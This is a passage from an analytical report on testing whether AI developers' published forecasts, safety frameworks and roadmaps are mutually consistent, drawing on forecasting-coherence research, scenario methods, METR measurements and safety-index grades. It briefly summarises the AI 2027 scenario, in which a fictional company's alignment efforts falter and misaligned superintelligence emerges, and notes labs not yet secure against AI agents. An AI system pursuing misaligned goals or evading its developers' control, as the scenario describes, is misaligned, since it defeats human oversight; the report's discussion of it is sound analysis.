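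Studies can also exaggerate the link if they score coherence and accuracy on the same answers. Perfectly accurate answers are automatically coherent, so careless responding alone can produce a correlation. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by comparing people's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. They asked 268 people, from poker novices to experts, how often various three-card combinations would come up in 1,000 deals, and asked the same about equivalent draws of colored balls. Each set had three questions that together covered every possibility, so coherent answers added up to 1,000. Of the 90 correlations, 68 were significantly positive and none was significantly negative.

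Card odds have exact answers, unlike forecasts of AI progress. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) tested forecasters with a questionnaire on the rules of probability. People who scored higher were more accurate in three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, and the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other trait the researchers measured. However, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, note that past accuracy consistently predicts future accuracy better than any other factor, including coherence. If enough of a developer's forecasts have come due, its accuracy on them should count for more than its coherence.

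Coherence can also help combine many people's judgments. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalyzed a quiz in which 58 students gave probabilities for related statements on 60 topics. For example, the statements might be that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. Giving more weight to coherent students reduced the average error of the group's answers by up to 21.4 percent compared with a simple average. In a second data set, where 2,858 people solved problems that required Bayes' theorem, the reduction reached 38.0 percent. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of group size and weighting formula. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, which first analyzed the quiz, reported an improvement of up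 to 30 percent with a different measure of error.

In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and Poor applied the method to nearly half a million real forecasts about the 2008 US presidential election, made by about 16,000 people. The weights significantly improved accuracy.

Coherence predicted knowledge better when related statements were far apart in the quiz. Students who saw them one after another could make their answers coherent without knowing who had walked on the moon first. When dozens of other questions separated the statements, the students who stayed coherent were more often those who knew the answer. Coherence on other topics was a much weaker predictor, so a company with coherent forecasts about compute may still be poorly informed about its safeguards.

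Collins and colleagues also found people who were coherent but wrong, some of them confidently. In the Bayes' theorem task, four people answered 50 percent to everything. Those answers happened to be coherent, so the strictest weighting gave the four so much influence that large groups did slightly worse than medium-sized ones.

### Consistency checks for language models

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) set out the approach that later studies of language models build on. The researchers collected 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. A language model then wrote related questions. For example, it turned "Will A happen?" and "Will B happen?" into "Will both happen?" and "Will either happen?" Further automated steps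 favored combinations on related subjects and rejected those with faulty logic. The researchers asked the forecaster each question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

Their arbitrage metric resembles the arbitrage profit of the previous section, but the bettor trades with a market maker whose payments depend on the logarithm of the probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its complement probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

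−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 50 and 60 percent miss a total of 100 percent by ten points, as do forecasts of 89 and 1 percent. The previous section's measure would give each pair 0.05. The logarithmic version gives the first pair about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check, and the second about 0.057. It is stricter near certainty, which suits forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between 1 and 11 percent matters a great deal.

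The table shows how strongly violations of each check correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The last column shows whether someone who answers 50 percent to every question would pass the check.

| Check | Condition | Platform questions | News questions | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
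| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
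| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of its values given B and given not B, weighted by their probabilities | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

The two conditional checks tracked accuracy best on both sets of questions. They are also among the three checks that the lazy strategy fails, which may partly explain this. They are hard to apply to AI developers, whose safety frameworks contain many conditions but who almost never publish the conditional probabilities these checks need.

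Averaged over all ten checks, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second metric, based on how far answers depart from what random sampling would produce, gave 0.85 and 0.66. Some of this correlation reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a college-level exam unrelated to forecasting correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than random guessing, because including them would have inflated the correlation.

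In 2024, capable models still failed even simple consistency checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. A year later, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models did very well on two basic tests, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. Finer measurements are now needed to tell good forecasters apart.

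### How incoherence depends on the questions

Andrews and Sarkar made such measurements in September 2026 by testing all of a model's answers together instead of checking them against one rule at a time. They drew 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date in late 2025. For each, they showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They asked each question in a fresh session and collected 365,100 answers across 15 models and many variations of the questions.

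The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings of the models by coherence and by accuracy largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. The training data of several models may have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

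Andrews and Sarkar ran the variations on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Adding an irrelevant note to the question, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent, significantly increased incoherence. The largest increases, about tenfold, came from notes like an admission that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 percent. Across all five repetitions, 95 percent of the answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause.

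Questions that linked two stocks or two days also made the model less coherent. Asking more questions could have caused part of the increase, so the researchers compared sets of eight events that differed only in how tightly they were linked. The tightly linked sets still had higher arbitrage profits, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. A developer's forecasts about capabilities, safeguards and compute are similarly linked, so they are harder to keep coherent than separate predictions. But when the model saw all 14 events in a single question, its incoherence almost disappeared.

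The same study is one of the few to test distant forecasts. The model had average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 when asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years later. These figures are three to four times the next-day figure, but the ten-year figure is no worse than the two-year one. Nobody knows yet whether more coherent forecasts at these distances are also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which should eventually provide some evidence.

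### Coherent forecasts that imply something absurd

Forecasts can obey every law of probability and still be implausible together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that forecasts an 8 percent chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7 percent chance that it invades Austria. The forecasts are coherent, because an invasion of Austria would count as the first event and has a lower probability. But they imply that if Russia invades such a country, there is about an 88 percent chance (7 divided by 8) that it invades Austria.

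FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasting, tested nine AI agents in 2026 on 1,430 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved, giving them only web pages from before the outcomes. An AI reviewer then looked for implausible combinations of forecasts and adjusted them. FutureSearch measured inconsistency by how many probability points the reviewer moved the forecasts per question. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least adjustment (0.96 points) and was the most accurate, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most (2.04 points) and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The inconsistency measure distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, distinguished 22.

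These results are less independent of accuracy than they look. FutureSearch argues that spotting the Austrian mistake takes no forecasting talent, but it takes knowledge of European politics. If the reviewer has better world knowledge than the agent, it will make its largest changes where the agent is most wrong, and the measure will track accuracy even if the agent's consistency is unrelated to its accuracy. A reviewer that was shown each forecast separately would be a useful control. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result, since it designed the benchmark, the agents' research setup and the repair step.

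The idea is still useful for reading developers' claims. A company might give a 30 percent chance that some developer automates AI research by the end of 2027, and a 28 percent chance that it does so itself. These forecasts would pass any coherence test, but they imply that if anyone succeeds by then, there is a 93 percent chance that this company is among those that do. Someone compiling forecasts can calculate and publish these implied probabilities, but should list them separately from logical failures, because calling them absurd requires an opinion about the industry.

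### Whether repairing forecasts makes them more accurate

If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's answers to related questions with the consistent set that a bettor would trade towards. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to make the replacements, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

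This does not contradict the proof that some coherent set is always better, because the proof concerns total error over all the related questions, while an accuracy test may score only the original one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one point at 40 percent and by at least five points at 50 percent. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45 percent for both. If the true probabilities are 40 and 30 percent, this correction makes the first forecast less accurate, although total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

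Yuan and colleagues used the forecaster's reasoning to help correct inconsistent forecasts. They trained a small language model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions, then revise the forecasts. On 1,587 test questions, this improved the Brier score of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 by 9.3 percent and reduced inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7 percent. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all the inconsistency but improved accuracy by 2.8 percent. A language model without the training also made the forecasts fully consistent, but made them 4 percent less accurate.

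FutureSearch's repair improved all nine agents, four of them significantly. The gains in Brier score ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0031 and were generally larger for the less consistent agents. In both studies, the successful repair used information beyond the probabilities. Similarly, an outsider who finds that two of a developer's dates conflict has no good way to tell which one to distrust without knowing the reasons behind each.

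### From forecasters to companies

The people and models in these experiments gave numerical answers to the questions they were given. Apart from rewards for accuracy in some tournaments, they had no incentive to give one answer over another. A company, by contrast, chooses what to publish and can leave out any forecast that conflicts with the rest.

Vague wording can also hide a lot of incoherence. In the stock experiment, the least coherent model had an average arbitrage profit of about 0.20. A profit of 0.20 means that the forecasts could be made coherent without moving any of them by more than 20 percentage points. "Plausible" can reasonably be read as 10 to 50 percent, a range that extends 20 points on either side of its midpoint. If the model had expressed each forecast in words that vague, a set of answers with that profit would have passed as coherent.

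A company's forecasts can also look inconsistent because they come from different people. Suppose the head of research thinks a capability has a 45 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028, while the head of security says 20 and 30 percent. If one document quotes the head of research for 2027 and another quotes the head of security for 2028, the company's forecast appears to fall from 45 to 30 percent as the deadline gets later, even though each person's forecasts are consistent and one of them may well be right.

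The most serious difference is that companies benefit more from some forecasts than from others. A developer that wants to impress investors could raise all its capability forecasts together. If its staff privately believe a capability has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 40 percent chance by 2028, it could publish 40 and 70 percent, and its forecasts would still be coherent.

Dogmatic forecasters, like the one in the previous section who was certain that all stocks would rise by 150 percent, also get perfect consistency scores. If the future goes as they expect, every event they priced at 1 happens and every event they priced at 0 does not, so each bet breaks even and no profit is guaranteed. A company that was certain every capability and safeguard would arrive on its scheduled day would therefore have an arbitrage profit of zero, provided the schedule was logically possible.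 If all its forecasts were wrong, its Brier score would be 1, the worst possible.

In one respect, consistency may matter more for AI developers than for the experimental subjects, who could not influence the outcomes they forecast. A developer can help meet its own targets and commitments, so inconsistency among them can cause failure as well as indicate poor knowledge. For example, when two plans need the same engineers at the same time, at least one is likely to slip.

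The experiments also suggest checking for inconsistencies between separately written documents. The language model was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the events together, and the students' coherence was a weaker sign of their knowledge when related statements came in a row. A team that drafts and edits a roadmap as a whole also sees its claims together, so the roadmap's internal consistency is weak evidence of insight. Agreement between documents that different teams wrote months apart would be stronger evidence, unless the teams worked from the same talking points.

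### An experiment on organizations

Researchers could test directly whether the link between coherence and accuracy in individual forecasters also holds for companies. They would need organizations with dated plans that succeed or fail within a year or two, such as drug developers or data center builders. Several people in each organization would privately give probabilities for the same list of events, covering technical results, safety requirements and resources. The researchers would spread related questions over several weeks, keep the answers sealed, and separately collect whatever the organization published about the same events. After the outcomes were known, they would compare accuracy with the coherence of both the private and the published forecasts. They should measure coherence and accuracy on different questions, as in the poker study, and check whether coherence predicts anything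 that the organization's past accuracy does not.

Half the organizations, chosen at random, would show their forecasts to investors immediately, and the other half would keep them confidential until the outcomes were known. Comparing the two groups would show how much having something to gain distorts the forecasts. Within each half, some organizations, also chosen at random, would let communications staff reconcile the forecasts before release. If this editing made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate, readers should give developers little credit for publishing consistent claims.

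The main obstacle is finding enough participants. The study would need about 30 organizations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The 2025 review of safety frameworks covered only twelve AI developers, so most participants would have to come from other industries. Even a few AI developers would be worth including, because their sealed answers would show how far their published forecasts differ from what their staff believe.

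## Using scenarios to test whether dated claims can all hold

An outsider can also test whether dated claims could all come true, without assigning them probabilities. The outsider writes a scenario, a dated sequence of events in which every claim holds, and notes what else would have to happen.

Suppose a developer says that it will release an automated AI researcher by March 31, 2027, that outside experts test each of its models for 90 days before release, and that it will train this model in a data center opening on February 1, 2027. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Testing would have to start by December 31, 2026 for a March 31 release, a month before the data center opens. The developer might reply that testers can start with an early version trained elsewhere, but it had not published that condition.

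### Checking combinations of conditions

Cross-consistency assessment is a step in morphological analysis, which the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky devised for listing every form that a solution to a problem could take. Analysts list the relevant factors and a few possible conditions for each. They then check whether each pair of conditions from different factors can coexist, and delete every combination that contains an impossible pair. This saves a lot of work in large problems, since ten factors with four conditions each have 1,048,576 combinations but only 720 pairs.

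Tom Ritchey, who developed the technique at Sweden's defense research agency, distinguishes between pairs that are logically contradictory, pairs that are empirically implausible, and pairs that only violate a norm. Early capability with late safeguards violates a norm, since many safety frameworks forbid it, but it can still happen, and deleting it would remove the most important case from the analysis.

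Empirical judgments can also go wrong. In 2025 an analyst might have judged that capabilities could not accelerate sharply without faster growth in compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are now confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain a recent acceleration at Anthropic. And because the technique compares conditions only in pairs, it would miss the conflict among the three claims about the data center.

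Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, looks at all the factors together. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts use literature, experts or their own estimates to judge how strongly each state of each factor promotes or inhibits every state of the others. They usually score these influences from −3 to +3. ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where the method originated, recommends such methods on its page *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* for topics that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complex to work out in their heads.

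The matrix below describes an invented developer. "Early" capability means automated AI research by mid-2027, and "ready" safeguards are in place by then. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| Influence of | Capability early | Capability later | Safeguards ready | Safeguards late | Compute fast | Compute slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability early | | | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
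| Capability later | | | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Safeguards ready | +1 | −1 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards late | −1 | +1 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Compute fast | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Compute slow | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | | |

The scores are based on three assumptions. First, if capability arrives early, it leaves less time for safeguards and attracts money for compute. Second, if safeguards are late, they hold back capability because the developer has promised to wait for them. Third, fast growth in compute creates more sites to protect.

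A combination is self-consistent if no factor has an alternative state that would receive a higher total score from the other factors' chosen states. Suppose the developer claims early capability, ready safeguards and fast compute. Early capability passes, with +1 from the safeguards and +2 from compute, and so does fast compute, with +2. But ready safeguards receive −2 from capability and −1 from compute, a total of −3, while late safeguards would receive +3, so the combination fails. Only two of the eight combinations pass: early capability with late safeguards and fast compute, and later capability with ready safeguards and slow compute.

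This verdict depends heavily on the judgment that early capability makes it harder to have safeguards ready. Early capability might help instead, if the AI systems that automate research also do safety work. Changing the score for early capability's effect on ready safeguards from −2 to +1, and on late safeguards from +2 to −1, gives both states a total of zero. The developer's combination then passes, and so does the same combination with late safeguards. With scores of +2 and −2, every combination that passes has ready safeguards, and the matrix no longer contains a dangerous case.

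*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are problematic for assessing risk, because risk estimates should err on the high side. Leaving out a combination of factors ignores its risk, even if the combination is only somewhat unlikely. The paper describes a version that lets analysts enter probabilities for the factors and for how they depend on one another.

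### Working backward from "powerful AI"

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked backward from Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 to see what would have to happen first. Anthropic's comparison of such AI to Nobel Prize winners is hard to test, so he listed work that the systems should be able to automate. This included all or virtually all AI research and development, nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or lab in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though there might not be enough compute to automate all those jobs at once. Greenblatt would consider the forecast clearly false if AI systems obviously lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027. He expected automated AI research to be the easiest to judge, at least for developers' own staff.

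Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by about September 2025, which Greenblatt believed had not happened. But the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster people work. Greenblatt therefore worked out intermediate predictions himself, assuming fairly smooth progress and powerful AI in March 2027.

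He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, which reaches a comparable level of AI in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had placed it in June 2025, 27 months before that level. To reach that level by March 2027, he had to fit those 27 months into 17, so he compressed the scenario to about 60 percent of its length. The table gives the resulting path. A speed-up of 2 means AI is as valuable to the company as having its research engineers do all their engineering work twice as fast.

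| Date | What the path requires |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speed-up of 1.3 (starting point) |
| March 2026 | Speed-up of 1.8; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Speed-up of almost 3; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Speed-up of about 5; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI automates all or virtually all research engineering |
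| February 2027 | AI automates all or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI finishes training |

He also suggested a sign for October or November 2026 that would be fairly practical to test. AI would usually be able to complete huge programming projects from scratch, such as rewriting the Rust compiler in C with similar performance, and would do so about 30 times faster than a small human team.

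Greenblatt doubted the path mainly because it was so much faster than existing trends. Going from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June is a tenfold increase in working hours, which means doubling in less than a month. METR originally measured a doubling time of about seven months. Even in April 2026, after faster progress, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported estimates of 4 to 4.5 months. Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, at a 50 percent success rate, and guessed that the figure for real engineering tasks inside a company would be about half that. He therefore expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 on the path, with a speed-up of 1.75.

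Progress could beat the trend if AI sped up its own development. Greenblatt thought this would come too late, because even making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster. He thought breakthroughs large enough to beat the trend came about once a decade. He also expected the last few skills needed for full automation to take a while, and saw a good chance that powerful AI would arrive a further one to four years after engineering was automated. He wrote that most of this applied equally to OpenAI's goal of automated AI research by March 2028.

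He had some sympathy for the counterargument that the trend rested on a short history, since AI had barely been able to do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier. He thought there was a 15 percent chance that engineers would be more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

### What happened by December 2026

The speed-up that the path required for March 2026 probably arrived, though perhaps late. In August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, listed widely varying estimates. An Anthropic staff survey from April averaged 4 for coding, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all AI research labor. Staff surveys deserve limited weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the survey cited in the report provided little evidence because of problems such as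 sample size and framing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most informative source for the later signs. It is the source of the November news reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as before. Lorica explains that the estimated speedup of about 2 covers well-defined tasks and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

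These figures describe how fast the models improve, whereas Greenblatt's signs describe how much faster engineers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labor would have to speed up to double the rate of progress. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

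That would be double the speed-up on Greenblatt's path for September. His own rule of thumb gives the same answer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's contribution to the pace of progress at 1.7, which he thought engineers working ten times faster might produce. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modeling. The answer also changes a lot with the starting figure. Running Cotra's steps from 1.4 instead of 2 gives a speed-up of roughly 3 before the allowance for harder ideas, which would match the path for June but fall short of it for September.

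METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that doesn't rely on people's impressions. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and asked to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This measures the gain from one model to another on one task, so it can't be compared directly with the speed-ups on the path.

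The sign for December, the automation of research engineering, had not appeared publicly by early that month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These results concern research and judgment more than engineering, so they bear more directly on the sign for February. METR (2026) also judged, based on observations from September, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, which likewise bears more directly on the February sign.

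AI has therefore probably sped up engineers more than Greenblatt expected, but it has not automated their work as early as the path requires. Powerful AI by early 2027 remains possible. Greenblatt wrote in advance that even if June 2026 matched the path, he would raise his probability of this from 6 percent to only about 15 percent. When Lifland and colleagues restricted their forecasting model to futures that fit METR's estimate, its median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027, the same month as in Greenblatt's path. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

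If a sign predicted by Greenblatt's path doesn't appear on time, that counts against the path. It counts against Anthropic's forecast only if no other path leads to powerful AI on time. The path also helps check safeguards because it replaces a vague capability date with a sequence of steps. On this path, a safeguard against automated AI research would be late if it arrived after February 2027, so Anthropic's July 2027 security goal would be late.

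### *AI 2027* and its security step

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, puts capabilities and safety work on one timeline. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates most of its research by mid-2027 and then builds a superhuman AI researcher. OpenBrain's attempts to align its systems become increasingly shaky, and misaligned superintelligence exists by the end of the year. OpenBrain also upgrades its security in mid-2026, to a level that protects against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees.

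In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the security level, because they were not yet secure against current AI agents, though protection of the models' weights alone might look better. If the whole scenario ran at that slower pace, the upgrade would be due between about September 2026 and January 2027, so its absence in August was not evidence that security had fallen behind capabilities.

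The comparison looked different by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, by METR's estimate, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario, at a level the scenario had placed around April 2027. In the scenario, the security upgrade comes well before that. Unless the companies had caught up since August, they had reached the acceleration without the security that was supposed to precede it. Whether a safeguard is late can thus depend on which measure of capability is used to compare real progress with the scenario, so an outsider should choose the measure before looking at the result.

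The pace estimates have changed repeatedly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first gave a figure of 65 percent in February and later revised it to about 75 percent. A verdict based on a scenario therefore needs a date, as do the rows of a claim table.

The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. A test of a developer's claims can't always assume this, because many developers have committed to stop if safeguards are not ready. If a capability arrives before its safeguards in a scenario, the scenario has to include the stop, which might delay later capabilities the developer has forecast. The claims are consistent only if the safeguards are ready in time or the stop is short enough that the later capabilities still arrive when forecast.

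### Limits and remedies

A story in which all the claims come true shows that they are compatible, but the story may still be very unlikely. If each of the six steps after October 2025 on Greenblatt's path had an 80 percent chance, given the steps before it, the whole path would have only a 26 percent chance. The forecast would be at least that likely, because it could also come true in other ways, such as through a late breakthrough. Writing down a probability for each step shows how likely the whole path is and which step the outcome depends on most.

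Adding events to a scenario tends to make it seem more likely to readers, although it can never make the scenario more probable. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Forecasters asked about a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave higher probabilities than those asked about a suspension alone. Readers may make the same mistake with a scenario that includes named models and monthly milestones.

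If an analyst can't find a scenario in which all the claims hold, the analyst may have missed one. In the data center example, someone who didn't think of testing an early version would conclude that the claims can't all hold. The analyst should therefore name the assumption that rules out every scenario and ask the developer whether it is true.

Having several people write scenarios reduces this risk if they work independently. FutureSearch (2025), which contributed to the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, forecast that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, a disagreement that the main story does not show. But published forecasts are less independent than their number suggests. Greenblatt based his path on *AI 2027* and thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Cotra in turn thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo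 and Lifland. METR's report was the largest single influence on the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. A better test would have people from different fields write their scenarios before reading one another's, with at least one of them trying to show how the claims could fail.

The developer could help most by publishing the intermediate steps it expects, with dates and probabilities. Greenblatt wished that Anthropic had made predictions for 2026. Even three or four such steps would have let outsiders check Anthropic's safety goals against the company's own expectations instead of their reconstruction of them.

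## Studies comparing the documents of many developers

Greenblatt could work backward from Anthropic's published forecast because it included a date. For most developers, an outsider has less to start from. Several groups of researchers have scored the public documents of between seven and sixteen companies by a common method. None tested whether a company's forecasts fit its safety plans, but their results show how much of a claim table an outsider can fill in for each developer and how often the entries change without notice.

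### Grades for safety plans

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, a report card on AI companies, about twice a year. The Institute's staff gather evidence from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts then gives each company letter grades in six domains, including "existential safety", which covers a company's preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Each expert decides how to weigh the evidence within a domain. The Institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

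The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) covered seven companies. It reported that companies claimed they would achieve AGI within the decade, yet none scored above D for existential safety. Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D-, and the other five, including OpenAI, an F. One reviewer wrote that "none of the companies has anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping such systems safe and controllable.

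The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D each. The newest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies and evidence up to June 3, 2026. It raises Anthropic and OpenAI to a D+, leaves Google DeepMind at a D, and gives the other six an F. Small changes like these deserve little weight. OpenAI's overall grade, for example, fell from C+ to C because its average dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and the 2026 report lists the new grade as C in its table but C+ in its text.

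A low grade for a plan does not by itself show inconsistency. The Institute's scale defines D as a weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans, and F as no credible strategy. A company that expects human-level AI by 2030 and has no plan for controlling it may be reckless, but it hasn't contradicted itself, because having no plan is not a claim that could conflict with its forecast. The French developer Mistral also received an F, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that he doesn't believe in AGI, so the lack of a plan is consistent with his view. Anthropic's plan received a better grade, but it has to be consistent with a much more demanding forecast.

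A weak plan is inconsistent with a company's other statements only if one of them requires a strong plan, such as a claim that its safeguards will be ready before the capability arrives. An outsider could then apply the bound F − G on the chance that the capability comes first, where F refers to the capability and G to its safeguards. But G has to be the developer's own estimate. If the reviewers supply it, the calculation mostly shows that they disagree with the developer, which is a dispute about accuracy. The Future of Life Institute looked for published estimates of how likely each company's alignment or control methods are to fail, and found none from any of the nine companies.

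The Index comes closer to testing consistency where it compares a company's statements over time. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if safeguards fell short. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. As with Amodei's positions, these are compatible because the pause they describe would require companies in several countries to stop together. But a reader can't infer a company's own rules from its leaders' support for a pause.

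### Promises and evidence that companies kept them

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 review of twelve developers, examined the wording of their policies more closely. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI took 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each developer, they published a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations and their reasoning. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

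The results on risk tolerance, the amount of risk a developer is willing to accept, are the worst for a consistency check. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also left themselves discretion over important decisions, for example by writing that they "may consider" pausing. Such wording makes many comparisons impossible to test.

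Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors. A claim table then needs to include other companies' behavior in its conditions column, because a safeguard may no longer be required once a rival releases a model without it. If two developers may each relax their rules when the other does, both could end up with weaker safeguards without violating either framework.

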